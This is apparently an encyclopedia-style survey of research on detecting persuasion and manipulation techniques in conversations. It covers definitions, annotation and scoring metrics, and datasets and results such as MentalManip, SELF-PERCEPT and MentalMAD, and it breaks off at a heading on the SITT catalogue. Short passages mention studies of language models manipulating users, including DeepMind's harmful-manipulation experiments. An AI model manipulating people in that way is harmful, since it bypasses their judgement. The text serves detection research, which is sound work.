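# Detecting persuasion and social influence techniques in dialogue with language models

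## What it means to detect an influence technique in a conversation

Detecting an influence technique in a conversation means identifying where one speaker is trying to shape what another thinks, feels or does, and how. That speaker can be a person or a chatbot, and either a person or a program can do the detecting. The task is part of natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Researchers have built automatic detectors since about 2010, and many recent ones are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

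In an invented exchange, Dana asks her brother Tom whether he is free on Saturday, because she is moving flat. Tom says he was hoping for a quiet weekend. "When you moved, I took two days off work," Dana says. "But fine, I'll get the sofa down the stairs on my own." Tom tells her he'll be there at nine.

Most readers will hear a guilt trip. Getting from that impression to something a researcher can score takes four separate tasks.

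### Presence, name, span, explanation

The most basic task is to decide whether influence is present at all. A labeller can do this for the whole conversation (dialogue-level detection) or for each turn (turn-level detection). In both cases, someone has to decide what counts as influence. Dana's opening question is an attempt to get Tom to do something, but few people would want a detector that flags every request.

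Naming the technique, the particular way one person influences another, is more demanding. *From Detection to Explanation* (Markiewicz, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the EmoSocInflu dataset, defines guilt as making a person feel guilty so that they become more willing to grant a request and relieve the feeling. That fits Dana well. But she is also reminding Tom of a favour he owes her, and the SITT catalogue of techniques, from *Unraveling SITT* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025), has a category for appeals to reciprocity. A careful labeller could choose guilt, reciprocity or both.

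Detecting a technique also involves identifying its span, the stretch of text in which it occurs. The span could be just the remark about the sofa, or it could start with the two days off work. Markiewicz and colleagues told their annotators to mark full sentences, and to mark every sentence when a technique runs over several. This prevents disagreements about where a phrase begins, but it doesn't settle whether Dana's first sentence is part of the span.

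The last part is the explanation, a sentence or two on why the label fits. Here, it could be that Dana contrasts her own sacrifice with Tom's reluctance so that saying no would feel ungrateful. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, but it is faithful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might choose the label because of the word "fine" and then write a convincing explanation about guilt.

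Detecting an influence technique in a conversation also involves identifying who is using it. *CLAIM* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,063 courtroom dialogues in which annotators decided whether each dialogue was manipulative, then who the primary manipulator was, then which techniques that person used. If they misidentified the manipulator, their list of techniques would be wrong too, because a lawyer's pressure is a different technique from a witness's evasion.

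Detecting a technique does not establish whether it worked. Tom gave in, but Dana's line would have the same label if he had refused. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants. The frequency of manipulative cues in a model's replies did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so counting techniques is a poor way to measure their effect.

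### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Social influence is any process by which one party shapes another's beliefs, feelings or behaviour. It includes persuasion, which works openly through reasons or appeals the other person can weigh, and manipulation, which is covert or deceptive, or exploits a weakness to bypass the person's judgement. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues draw roughly these distinctions, as does *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on exposing manipulative tactics in language models.

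Akbulut and colleagues define these terms differently. They use "persuasion" as the broad term, which covers both benign "rational persuasion" and harmful manipulation. They count deception as a form of manipulation but exclude coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options. A "persuasion detector" in one paper may therefore detect what another paper calls manipulation, so a reader comparing the two has to check how each defines its terms.

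The disagreement over which cases belong on which side is harder to settle than the vocabulary, and guilt trips are hard to place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three families, which lead to different conclusions about Dana.

According to one family of accounts, manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, usually by staying hidden. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding. But Tom can tell what Dana is doing and what she wants. The encyclopedia raises the same objection, noting that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation.

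According to trickery accounts, the manipulator gets the target to adopt something faulty, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Dana's remark then counts as manipulation only if the guilt is undeserved or excessive. If she really did give up two days for him, perhaps Tom ought to feel a bit bad. Under pressure accounts, the test is the penalty she attaches to refusing, so she probably is manipulating him, if mildly.

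Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition of manipulation. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, suggests that the concept may rest on family resemblance, where cases overlap in their features but no single feature is common to all. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) takes a similar approach in its taxonomy for conversations between people and AI systems. The features it lists include hidden aims, exploitation of vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, and an act can count as manipulation without having all of them.

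Anne Barnhill's advice may be the most usable in this literature for anyone building a dataset. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that applied ethics often needs an agreed definition of manipulation less than a clear statement of which feature of the influence prompted the complaint. A label such as "guilt" identifies that feature. Two annotators who disagree about whether Dana manipulated Tom might still agree that she made him feel guilty to get help with a sofa.

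### Why a conversation is harder to label than a single text

Dana's second sentence, "I'll get the sofa down the stairs on my own," is a guilt trip because Tom has just hesitated. Without that context, it could be a cheerful update on the move.

Some techniques consist entirely of a sequence of turns. Markiewicz and colleagues illustrate cognitive exhaustion, which exploits someone's tiredness, with a person who asks for a moment's help, produces a short survey, and then asks the tired respondent to sign up for more projects. A detector that examines each turn separately would miss the technique because each request is ordinary on its own.

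*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) measured how much context helps with a related task, deciding whether a single turn shows that the listener has been persuaded. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to make this judgment. They were right on 91% of turns with the surrounding conversation and 68% without it.

Even with the earlier turns available, a model has to identify which of them matters. *CLUE* (Wu, Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) gives an example from a real Chinese chat. A speaker reacts to news of an extravagant gift with an exclamation that sounds angry in isolation, but the same speaker had used it playfully earlier, so surprise is the better reading. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose anger. After Wu and colleagues trained it to quote the evidence for its inferences, it chose surprise, and its average F1 (a measure of accuracy explained below)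 rose by 17.3% in relative terms on conversations like those in training and by 9.3% on unfamiliar kinds. The tasks involved inferring things like emotion and power relations, so the result bears on influence only indirectly, but it suggests that models can learn to look back for the right cue.

The speaker's aim is a different obstacle because it may not appear in the text. Under the definition of guilt above, the speaker induces the feeling *so that* the other person will comply. Dana may simply have resigned herself to carrying the sofa, in which case her words would not fit the definition. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) examined turns on which only two or three of five annotators had agreed about the emotion, and unclear intent was the most common category among them. It probably causes at least as much disagreement about influence labels, since purpose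 is part of what they mean.

A transcript also leaves out the speakers' relationship. Dana and Tom may have a running joke about the sofa, or Tom may have promised weeks ago to help. *Do we need to answer that question?* (2026) reports the same limit for annotators judging whether a question in a dialogue must receive an answer, because the judgement depends on shared context and intentions that a transcript doesn't show.

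*What People Choose Not to Say* (Bian, Liang et al., 2026) introduces InfoCon, a benchmark of 29,480 short clips from films and from social-deduction games, in which players hide their roles. Each clip has one of six labels for how the speaker handles information, such as full disclosure, selective withholding or evasion. The same words can fit different labels. Someone who mentions a purchase but leaves out the one sensitive item in it is withholding, but a viewer who doesn't know about the item will take the answer as complete. To assign the labels, AI agents used the whole video and an independent source, such as the screenplay, to reconstruct the facts, what the speaker knew and what an honest answer would have required. They then compared the actual answer with what honesty required.

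The tested models see only the clip, which lasts at most 12 seconds. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that some clips do not contain enough information to determine the label. In written dialogue also, if the annotators knew the plot and the model did not, part of a low score is due to that missing context.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a detector against gold annotation, the human labels for the same text. True positives (TP) are items the detector flagged correctly, false positives (FP) are false alarms, and false negatives (FN) are items it missed. From these come three measures:

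- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are right
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true items that the detector found
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots shift each other's opinions, reported 100 true positives, 67 false positives and 6 false negatives for its classifier of persuasion strategies. Precision is 100/167, or about 60%, and recall is 100/106, or about 94%. F1 is 73.3%, even though about two in every five flags were wrong. True recall may be lower than 94%, because the human checker corrected the classifier's labels instead of labelling from scratch, which makes it easy to overlook strategies the classifier missed.

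The probe without context in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* performed similarly, with 97% recall and 60% precision. It caught nearly every case because it flagged most of its inputs.

Researchers who test a detector on more than one technique must choose how to average its scores. Micro-averaging pools all the counts and computes one F1. Macro-averaging computes an F1 for each technique and takes the plain mean, so a rare technique weighs as much as a common one. Suppose the test data contain 90 cases of fear and 10 of embarrassment. The detector finds 81 of the fear cases and raises 9 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.90. It finds one of the embarrassment cases and raises one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.17. The macro average is 0.53. The micro average is 0.85, even though the detector missed nine of the ten embarrassment cases.

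Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues report micro-averaged scores for SITT, while Markiewicz and colleagues report macro-averaged scores. For spans, the latter average over every pairing of a technique with a dialogue, so each pairing counts equally regardless of the length of the marked passage. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, even though they come from overlapping teams and related dialogues.

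### Scoring a span

A predicted passage can be partly right, so span scores count characters. Markiewicz and colleagues use the example sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". The gold annotation marks "The quick" and, separately, "fox", while the model marks "quick brown fox".

With the spaces inside each passage counted, the gold spans hold 12 characters (9 + 3) and the prediction holds 15. They share the 8 characters in "quick" and "fox", and together they cover the 19 characters from "The" to "fox". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of shared characters divided by the number in either, which here is 8/19, or 0.42. Precision is 8/15 (0.53) and recall is 8/12 (0.67), which gives an F1 of 16/27, or 0.59.

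The same prediction scores 0.42 on IoU and 0.59 on F1. For any single text, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it is higher than IoU unless the match is perfect or there is no overlap. Neither score shows what kind of error the model made. Here it found two of the three marked words, missed "The", and wrongly included "brown", which a reader would probably forgive.

### Agreement between annotators

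Gold labels are only as reliable as the agreement between annotators, and raw agreement is misleading when a technique is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 turns. Both mark 10 turns as guilt, both leave 80 blank, and each marks 5 that the other leaves blank. They agree on 90 of the 100 turns, but 80 of those are turns that neither marked.

But each of them marked only 15 turns. Two people scattering 15 marks at random would both mark a given turn with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and both leave it blank with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. Chance alone therefore produces agreement of 0.745. Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

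kappa = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If guilt had been common, with each annotator marking 50 of the 100 turns and the two agreeing on 90, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. If one annotator marked 15 turns and the other marked none, they would still agree on 85% of turns, but kappa would be 0.

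We can use the same two annotators to estimate roughly what score a detector could reach. If we treat one annotator's labels as the gold standard and the other's as the detector's output, there are 10 true positives, 5 false positives and 5 false negatives. That gives an F1 of 0.67, so a model that matched a trained person would look mediocre on that data.

Some detectors give each case a score instead of a yes or no. Researchers often evaluate these detectors with AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

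### Early work

The first labels for this kind of work came from social psychology. Robert Cialdini's book *Influence* sets out six principles by which people get others to comply: reciprocity, commitment and consistency, social proof (doing what others do), liking, authority and scarcity. *Persuasion detection in conversation* (Gilbert, 2010), a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, turned these into an annotation scheme for 37 transcripts of hostage negotiations. On the longer transcripts, agreement between annotators (average kappa) rose from about 0.41 in the first round to 0.78 after they revised the scheme. According to AcaWiki's summary of the thesis, the revision improved the definitions and examples, added an "other" category, and removed "reason", which had been difficult to annotate. Some of the gain presumably came from dropping the hard cases. It is a little odd that the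 discarded label was the one closest to what philosophers mean by rational persuasion.

Ortiz (2010), in *Machine learning techniques for persuasion dectection in conversation*, tested three standard classifiers on negotiation transcripts labelled with Cialdini's model. They consistently beat the baseline F-score, but not by enough to be useful in practice, and the transcripts from the 1993 siege at Waco, Texas, differed markedly from the rest. Joel Young and colleagues described the corpus in a paper the next year. They had chosen negotiations because tweets, text messages and chat rooms contained few direct attempts to persuade, but even in the negotiations fewer than 12% of the 18,847 utterances were persuasive, according to AcaWiki's *A microtext corpus for persuasion detection in dialog*. The word pairs most predictive of persuasion included "that gun", "your family" and "I guarantee".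 A classifier that relies on these pairs has learned the language of sieges and would not help in Dana's case.

By 2022, when *Social Influence Dialogue Systems* (Chawla, Shi and colleagues) surveyed the field, much of the interest had moved to programs that do the influencing themselves. The paper proposed a category for systems that try to change a user's thoughts, opinions or behaviour, separate from task-oriented systems that book a restaurant and open-domain ones that keep a person company. The goals of these systems may conflict with the user's. The survey collected 22 datasets in four languages, covering negotiation games, charity appeals, price haggling, therapy and debate. Only some of the datasets had annotations for individual utterances. Ten came from crowdworkers and most of the others from records such as court transcripts, counselling sessions and Reddit threads, but none came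 from film or television.

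## Manipulation in film and television dialogue: MentalManip and its successors

Two years later, *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced film dialogue to the field with a dataset of 4,000 exchanges between pairs of characters. Student annotators recorded whether each exchange was manipulative, which techniques the manipulator used and which of the victim's weaknesses those techniques exploited. Other researchers have since retested these dialogues, added to their labels and turned them into speech, and the SITT catalogue reuses some of them.

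### Building the dataset

Wang and colleagues at Dartmouth College started from the Cornell Movie Dialogs Corpus, which holds 220,579 exchanges from 617 film scripts. Manipulation is rare in conversation, so they searched for it. For one of two searches, they gathered 175 stock phrases from web articles about manipulative people, such as "you are too sensitive" and, in an example from Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), "I know your manager". They found 1,406 dialogues with close matches to these phrases.

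MentalManip also used GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, to flag manipulative dialogues across the corpus. A manual check of 1,378 flagged dialogues found that only 464 were manipulative. The checked dialogues were used to train a small classifier, which picked 3,739 likely cases from all the dialogues GPT-4 Turbo had flagged. Removing duplicates and broken fragments left 4,876 dialogues to annotate, and 4,000 passed the final quality review.

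Seventeen college students labelled the dialogues, with three students assigned to each. If they thought a dialogue was manipulative, they could choose up to three techniques and two vulnerabilities. Their working definition of manipulation was using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's own benefit. This definition doesn't require concealment or deception, so it includes some of what other researchers would call persuasion.

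The table lists the eleven techniques. The counts come from *Detecting Mental Manipulation in Speech via Synthetic Multi-Speaker Dialogue* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and cover the dialogues on which all three annotators agreed about whether manipulation was present. The last two columns give GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 scores when it was given the definitions but no examples.

| Technique | What the manipulator does | Count | Precision | Recall |
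|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion or seduction | Uses charm, emotion or logic to lower someone's defences | 607 | 78% | 40% |
| Shaming or belittlement | Makes someone feel inferior through sarcasm or put-downs | 384 | 47% | 71% |
| Accusation | Suggests the victim is at fault, selfish or uncaring | 361 | 45% | 53% |
| Intimidation | Puts someone on the defensive with veiled threats | 321 | 48% | 86% |
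| Rationalization | Makes excuses for their own bad behaviour | 213 | 20% | 79% |
| Brandishing anger | Shocks someone into submission with a show of anger | 133 | 54% | 26% |
| Denial | Denies wrongdoing or feigns confusion | 87 | 18% | 86% |
| Evasion | Ignores the matter or answers vaguely | 83 | 21% | 71% |
| Playing the victim role | Seeks sympathy to divert attention from their conduct | 69 | 6% | 88% |
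| Feigning innocence | Implies that any harm was accidental | 58 | 18% | 82% |
| Playing the servant role | Passes off selfish aims as service to a noble cause | 30 | 14% | 100% |

The most common label, "persuasion or seduction", is also the loosest. It includes logical reasoning, so a sound argument could qualify if an annotator thought its purpose was to lower someone's guard. Inducing guilt has no label of its own, so Dana's remark about the two days off work might count as an accusation or as playing the victim.

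The five vulnerabilities are naivety, dependency on the manipulator, low self-esteem, over-responsibility (taking on undue blame) and over-intellectualization (finding reasons to excuse hurtful behaviour). Tom's label would probably be over-responsibility.

Annotators agreed on whether a dialogue was manipulative with a Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two labellers, of 0.596. Wang and colleagues released one version with majority labels for all 4,000 dialogues and a consensus version with the 2,915 on which all three annotators agreed. Technique and vulnerability labels needed two votes out of three. Of the 2,016 manipulative dialogues in the consensus version, 87% have an agreed technique but only 30% have an agreed vulnerability, which suggests that it is hard to judge what makes a character exploitable from six or seven lines of script.

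The annotators' comments point to other problems. They recognised some of the films, including *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, so they may have drawn on plot knowledge that a model reading the excerpt would lack. In some scenes the characters were manipulating each other. After long sessions the annotators also began to see manipulation everywhere.

### The first model results

About 69% of the consensus dialogues are manipulative, so a program that labels every dialogue manipulative would be right about 69% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 65.7% of the test dialogues zero-shot (from instructions alone) and 72.4% with three examples in the prompt. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, scored 69.6% zero-shot by labeling nearly every dialogue manipulative.

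Fine-tuning, or further training, on MentalManip worked best. Llama-2-13B reached 76.8% this way, and RoBERTa-base, a much smaller and older model, reached 76.6%. Fine-tuning Llama-2-13B on existing datasets about stress, hate speech and other related subjects helped little, with a best result of 72.7%.

Wang and colleagues had noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 tended to mistake profanity and other rudeness for manipulation. To measure this oversensitivity, they ran three models on the 899 non-manipulative dialogues in the consensus version. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 312 of them manipulative, Llama-2-13B 879 and Llama-2-7B 895. Rudeness is a plausible cause of these errors, but the researchers did not compare rude dialogues with polite ones. The dialogues were also unusually hard to classify, because a phrase list or a classifier had flagged nearly all of them as suspicious.

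Naming the technique was harder. GPT-4 Turbo's micro-averaged F1 was 0.41 zero-shot and 0.45 with two examples. As the table shows, it found most cases of the rare techniques but also produced many false positives. For "persuasion or seduction", it had high precision but low recall, perhaps because it did not treat ordinary persuasion as manipulative even when the annotators did.

### Intent-aware prompting

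Later in 2024, researchers tried to get more out of the same models by changing the instructions. Ma, Na and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting*, argued that people who are good at reading others' intentions are better at spotting manipulation, and that a model might benefit from doing the same thing explicitly. Their method has three steps:

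1. The model reads the whole conversation and summarises what the first speaker is trying to achieve.
2. It reads the conversation again and does the same for the second speaker.
3. It receives the conversation together with both summaries and decides whether there is manipulation.

GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.7% to 72.6% on a sample of about 875 consensus dialogues. The number of manipulative dialogues it missed fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Chain-of-thought prompting, which simply asks the model to reason step by step, gave 70.3% accuracy. Ma and colleagues report a relative gain of 7.2% in accuracy and a relative reduction of 30.5% in misses. The absolute gain in accuracy was 4.9 percentage points.

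They targeted misses because their pilot had about twice as many misses as false alarms, but the sample also had more than twice as many manipulative dialogues as non-manipulative ones. Their figures imply that zero-shot GPT-4 missed 31% of the manipulative dialogues and wrongly flagged 36% of the rest. With the intent summaries, it missed 21% and wrongly flagged 41%.

That could be a poor trade-off where manipulation is rare. In 1,000 conversations of which 50 are manipulative, the same rates would produce about 5 more correct detections and about 49 more false alarms. Everyday talk contains fewer conversations that merely resemble manipulation than this dataset does, so there would probably be fewer false alarms in practice. Ma and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because early detection matters in mental health care.

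They also checked the summaries by having two people read 50 manipulative dialogues and decide who the manipulator was. The two agreed 74% of the time before discussion, and the summaries identified the right person in 82% of cases. This check doesn't cover innocent conversations, where a hidden motive wrongly added to a summary would do the most harm.

The method seems to work only with a capable model. In *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and accuracy on MentalManip fell from 62.4% to 46.1%. With the prompt, the model missed nearly three quarters of the manipulative dialogues.

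*CLAIM* extended the idea to LegalCon, a set of courtroom dialogues averaging about 1,000 words. The transcripts come from real hearings, many in the US Supreme Court, and from staged television programmes such as *The People's Court*. The four authors labelled the dialogues themselves. On a subset of 100, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68 on whether there was manipulation and 0.59 on who the manipulator was. Agreement on techniques was lower, at 0.41 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha.

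The system passes intent summaries to four copies of a small model, Mistral-7B. One detects manipulation, another names the manipulator and the techniques, a third collects quotations as evidence, and the last combines the results. The system detected manipulation with 73.1% accuracy, against 66.7% for Mistral-7B with a handful of examples in its prompt. The gap was wider for naming the manipulator, at 60.9% against 48.1%. However, the four copies were fine-tuned on LegalCon and the comparison model was not, so it isn't clear how much dividing the task contributed.

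### SELF-PERCEPT and MultiManip

*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) bases its prompting method on self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. The model first lists what each participant says and does, looking for mismatches, such as someone who agrees but sighs. It then infers the participants' attitudes from this list, decides whether anyone is being manipulated, and names the technique.

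In one example, three contestants on the reality show *Survivor* argue about whether one of them has given up. In the first stage, GPT-4o quotes the line "You can't give up, bro" and describes the speaker as supportive and the man who denies giving up as defensive. Both descriptions are interpretations, so GPT-4o is already doing some of the inference that the method assigns to the second stage.

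The example comes from MultiManip, a set of 220 *Survivor* dialogues, each with three speakers. Khanna and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to search fan-made transcripts for each of the eleven MentalManip techniques and for conversations with no manipulation. Five students then labelled the results, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43. Each dialogue received the most frequently chosen label, even if fewer than half of the students chose it. In dialogues labelled as accusation, an average of only 1.8 of the five students had chosen that label.

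| Accuracy at naming techniques, 2025 | Zero-shot | With examples | Chain of thought | SELF-PERCEPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on MultiManip | 27% | 39% | 34% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MultiManip | 11% | 22% | 28% | 30% |
| GPT-4o on MentalManip | 11% | 22% | 35% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on MentalManip | 2% | 4% | 19% | 23% |

SELF-PERCEPT had the highest accuracy in all four comparisons, but on MultiManip with GPT-4o, its lead over prompting with examples was only about seven dialogues out of 220. Roughly half of the MultiManip dialogues are non-manipulative. If accuracy was calculated over all of them, as the paper's description suggests, a program that always answered "no manipulation" would have scored higher than every method in the table on that dataset. The paper's F1 scores are harder to use. It reports an F1 of 0.37 for GPT-4o, but the reported precision of 0.31 and recall of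 0.20 should give about 0.24.

### Adding the location of the influence

MentalManip's training labels apply to whole dialogues. Annotators could also highlight manipulative passages, but only to help with quality review. Abdidizaji, Kowsher and colleagues (2025) tried to locate such passages with a model in *Explainable Detection of Implicit Influential Patterns in Conversations via Data Augmentation*.

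They numbered the speakers' turns and asked an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which turns were manipulative. Because its answers varied, they asked ten times and had a larger Llama model combine the results. In one scene, a young man presses a frightened girl to sleep with him. Nine of the ten answers included his last reassurance, that there is nothing to worry about, seven included his claim to know she'd love it, and six included his opening flattery. The combined answer kept all three turns.

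Abdidizaji and colleagues then trained a Llama 3 model to produce these turn numbers. Next, they froze its weights, added a small set of new ones, and trained those to classify whole conversations.

They report improvements of 6% on detection, 33% on techniques and 43% on vulnerabilities. These are absolute gains in percentage points, measured against the Llama-2-13B that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned. Relative to that model's tiny scores on techniques and vulnerabilities, the improvements would be twelvefold and more than fiftyfold:

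| Accuracy on the consensus dialogues | Detection | Techniques | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned (2024) | 76.8% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned (2024) | 76.6% | 26.4% | 44.5% |
| Best Llama 3 model with turn locations (2025) | 82.6% | 35.7% | 44.6% |

The large gains come mostly from comparison with a weak baseline, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B. Accuracy here appears to require every label to be right. Llama-2-13B found 82% of the true techniques, but it listed so many techniques that it almost never got the full set right. Compared with RoBERTa-base, which Wang and colleagues had also tested, the new method is 9 points better on techniques and matches it on vulnerabilities.

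The 6-point gain on detection is more reliable, but its cause is uncertain. The new system uses newer base models as well as turn locations, and Abdidizaji and colleagues did not test a Llama 3 model fine-tuned without the locations. They say they checked a sample of the locations by hand and found them accurate, but they give no accuracy figure.

In one of their own examples, a character tells a friend not to go somewhere with a man he distrusts and suggests that she report him. When asked for the manipulative lines, the trained model picks out both pieces of advice and explains that they may undermine her autonomy, though most readers would see them as concern. Asking for the manipulative lines presupposes that there are some, which makes it easy for the model to find them.

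### ReaMent and learning from bad explanations

Gao and colleagues changed both the data and the training. Their dataset, ReaMent, contains 5,000 short dialogues from web videos. They sampled 102,000 segments from YTD-18M, a large corpus of automatic transcripts, and filtered them with a Llama model and MentalManip's list of phrases. They also added some randomly chosen dialogues that the filters had not flagged. Three annotators judged each of the 9,401 candidates, with agreement of 0.52 (Fleiss' kappa). In the final dataset, 68% of the dialogues are labeled "manipulative", and none are labeled by technique.

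The MentalMAD training method starts by creating extra training examples, a step called augmentation. A teacher model, LLaMA3-70B, takes two dialogues with the same label, recombines and alters their lines, and revises the result so that the label still fits. For 186 of 200 new dialogues checked, at least two of three evaluators thought the label still fit.

The next part is distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher model's output. Usually the student learns from the teacher's explanations of correct answers. That works less well for conversations without manipulation, because the teacher can only list what is absent, such as threats, gaslighting and blame-shifting. Gao and colleagues therefore also had the teacher write a faulty explanation for each dialogue and then criticise it. In the first phase, the student trains on these criticisms, correct explanations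 and yes-or-no answers together. The second phase drops the criticisms, and the third drops the explanations, leaving only the yes-or-no answers.

| Accuracy, 2025 | MentalManip | ReaMent | LegalCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "manipulative" every time | 69.1% | 70.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5 Chat, zero-shot | 72.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, zero-shot | 74.6% | 62.7% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, zero-shot | 73.9% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
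| MiniCPM3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.6% | 71.8% | 73.7% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, earlier distillation method | 77.2% | 74.5% | 89.9% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, MentalMAD | 78.6% | 80.0% | 91.3% |

The headline improvements of 14.0% in accuracy and 27.3% in macro F1 are relative, and each is the best case from a different pairing of model and dataset. For MiniCPM3-4B, the student model in the table, MentalMAD beats the earlier distillation method by 5.5 points on ReaMent and by 1.4 on each of the other datasets. The augmentation seems to matter on ReaMent, where the same model scored 3.7 points lower without it.

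The general-purpose models barely beat a baseline that always answers "yes". Judging by their scores on MentalManip, GPT-5 Chat flagged about 80% of the non-manipulative dialogues and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 64%. GPT-4 Turbo had flagged 35% in 2024, although with a different prompt and a larger set of dialogues. The newer models were therefore still oversensitive. On LegalCon, the same models flagged too few dialogues. GPT-5 Chat was right in 93.5% of the courtroom dialogues it flagged but found only 45.7% of the manipulative ones.

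This reversal suggests that much of the difficulty lies in guessing what each group of annotators counted as manipulation. A fine-tuned student model can learn that from thousands of examples, while a zero-shot model gets only a sentence or two of instructions. These 2025 models appear to be the newest general-purpose ones with published MentalManip scores, so it is unknown how well 2026 models would do.

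### From text to speech

Chen and colleagues converted MentalManip dialogues to audio to test whether tone of voice, which transcripts leave out, makes manipulation easier to recognise. They gave each character one of six synthetic voices, generated the turns separately and joined them with short pauses. They then gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts audio, four labelled examples and had it classify 340 of the clips.

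It detected 87 of the 250 manipulative clips, a recall of 34.8%, compared with 79% for GPT-4 Turbo on text with examples. It correctly classified 74 of the other 90 clips as non-manipulative. Of the 87 clips it detected, it labelled 43 as intimidation and 26 as persuasion or seduction. Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on how forceful or warm the voices sounded, and so missed techniques such as rationalization that depend on the words.

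The comparison with text is limited because the text scores come from other models. Chen and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on transcripts of the same dialogues, so its low recall could reflect the model as much as the medium. The choice of model also matters because they rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro and another system, which labeled too many non-manipulative clips as manipulative in pilot runs, and kept a model that applied the label less often.

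In a more informative test, eight student volunteers judged 100 of the conversations, some as text and some as audio. The original labels marked half of the conversations as manipulative. The volunteers' majority votes matched those labels 72% of the time for text and 56% for audio, while guessing would give 50%. The synthetic voices may partly explain the low agreement for audio, since a text-to-speech system that doesn't detect a threat may not make it sound like one.

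The 72% agreement for text affects how every score on MentalManip should be interpreted. Three earlier annotators had all agreed on these consensus dialogues, yet the new readers called only 31 of the 50 manipulative ones manipulative. They agreed with the original label on 41 of the 50 others. The MentalMAD version of MiniCPM3-4B correctly classified 90% of manipulative dialogues and 53% of the rest, which would also come to about 72% on an evenly split sample. The sample of readers is small, but a model that agreed with the original labels much more often than this might be learning the habits of 17 Dartmouth annotators as well as how to recognise manipulation.

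### Is scripted talk a fair test?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that film speech may not reflect natural communication, and Khanna and colleagues object that films follow familiar tropes. Screenwriters also have a reason to make manipulation noticeable, since the audience has to catch it in a few lines, whereas real manipulators want it to go unnoticed. Scores on film dialogue could therefore overstate how well models detect subtle manipulation.

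MultiManip partly addresses this objection. Its speakers are contestants on *Survivor* rather than fictional characters, and they manipulate each other in groups, where one person may manipulate another through a third. But *Survivor* rewards scheming, and its producers choose which moments to broadcast. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that the setting may limit how well the data generalize to less structured conversations. MultiManip also has only about ten dialogues per technique, too few to show which techniques a model handles well.

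ReaMent offers a better answer because it is larger and includes interviews, group discussions and outdoor activities, with hesitations and interruptions. But it is less independent of MentalManip than it appears, because the same phrase list helped select the dialogues and annotators qualified by matching at least 85% of MentalManip's labels on a test of 100 dialogues. Many of the speakers also knew they were on camera, and some of the material may not be spontaneous. One published example reads more like a sitcom than a conversation: a woman needs "a couple minutes to spruce up" before a visit, and her caller mutters "stupid cow".

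Manipulation is overrepresented in all these datasets. It makes up about half of MultiManip and between 60% and 70% of the others, while Gao and colleagues themselves describe it as rare in natural dialogue. A detector tuned on such data learns a base rate that is too high for ordinary conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* objects that earlier benchmarks use simulated or debate-style settings instead of the everyday requests for advice in which covert manipulation is most likely to occur at scale.

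A direct test would be to train a detector on film dialogue and try it on private messages between real people, but such messages are hard to obtain, for good reasons. In *ConVAWG*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using GPT-5.2 to generate more than 6,000 chats depicting abuse of women and girls, drawing on British reviews of domestic homicides. Researchers could test a film-trained detector on these chats without exposing real victims, but the abusers and victims in them are also invented.

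## A catalogue of 58 techniques: the SITT annotation scheme

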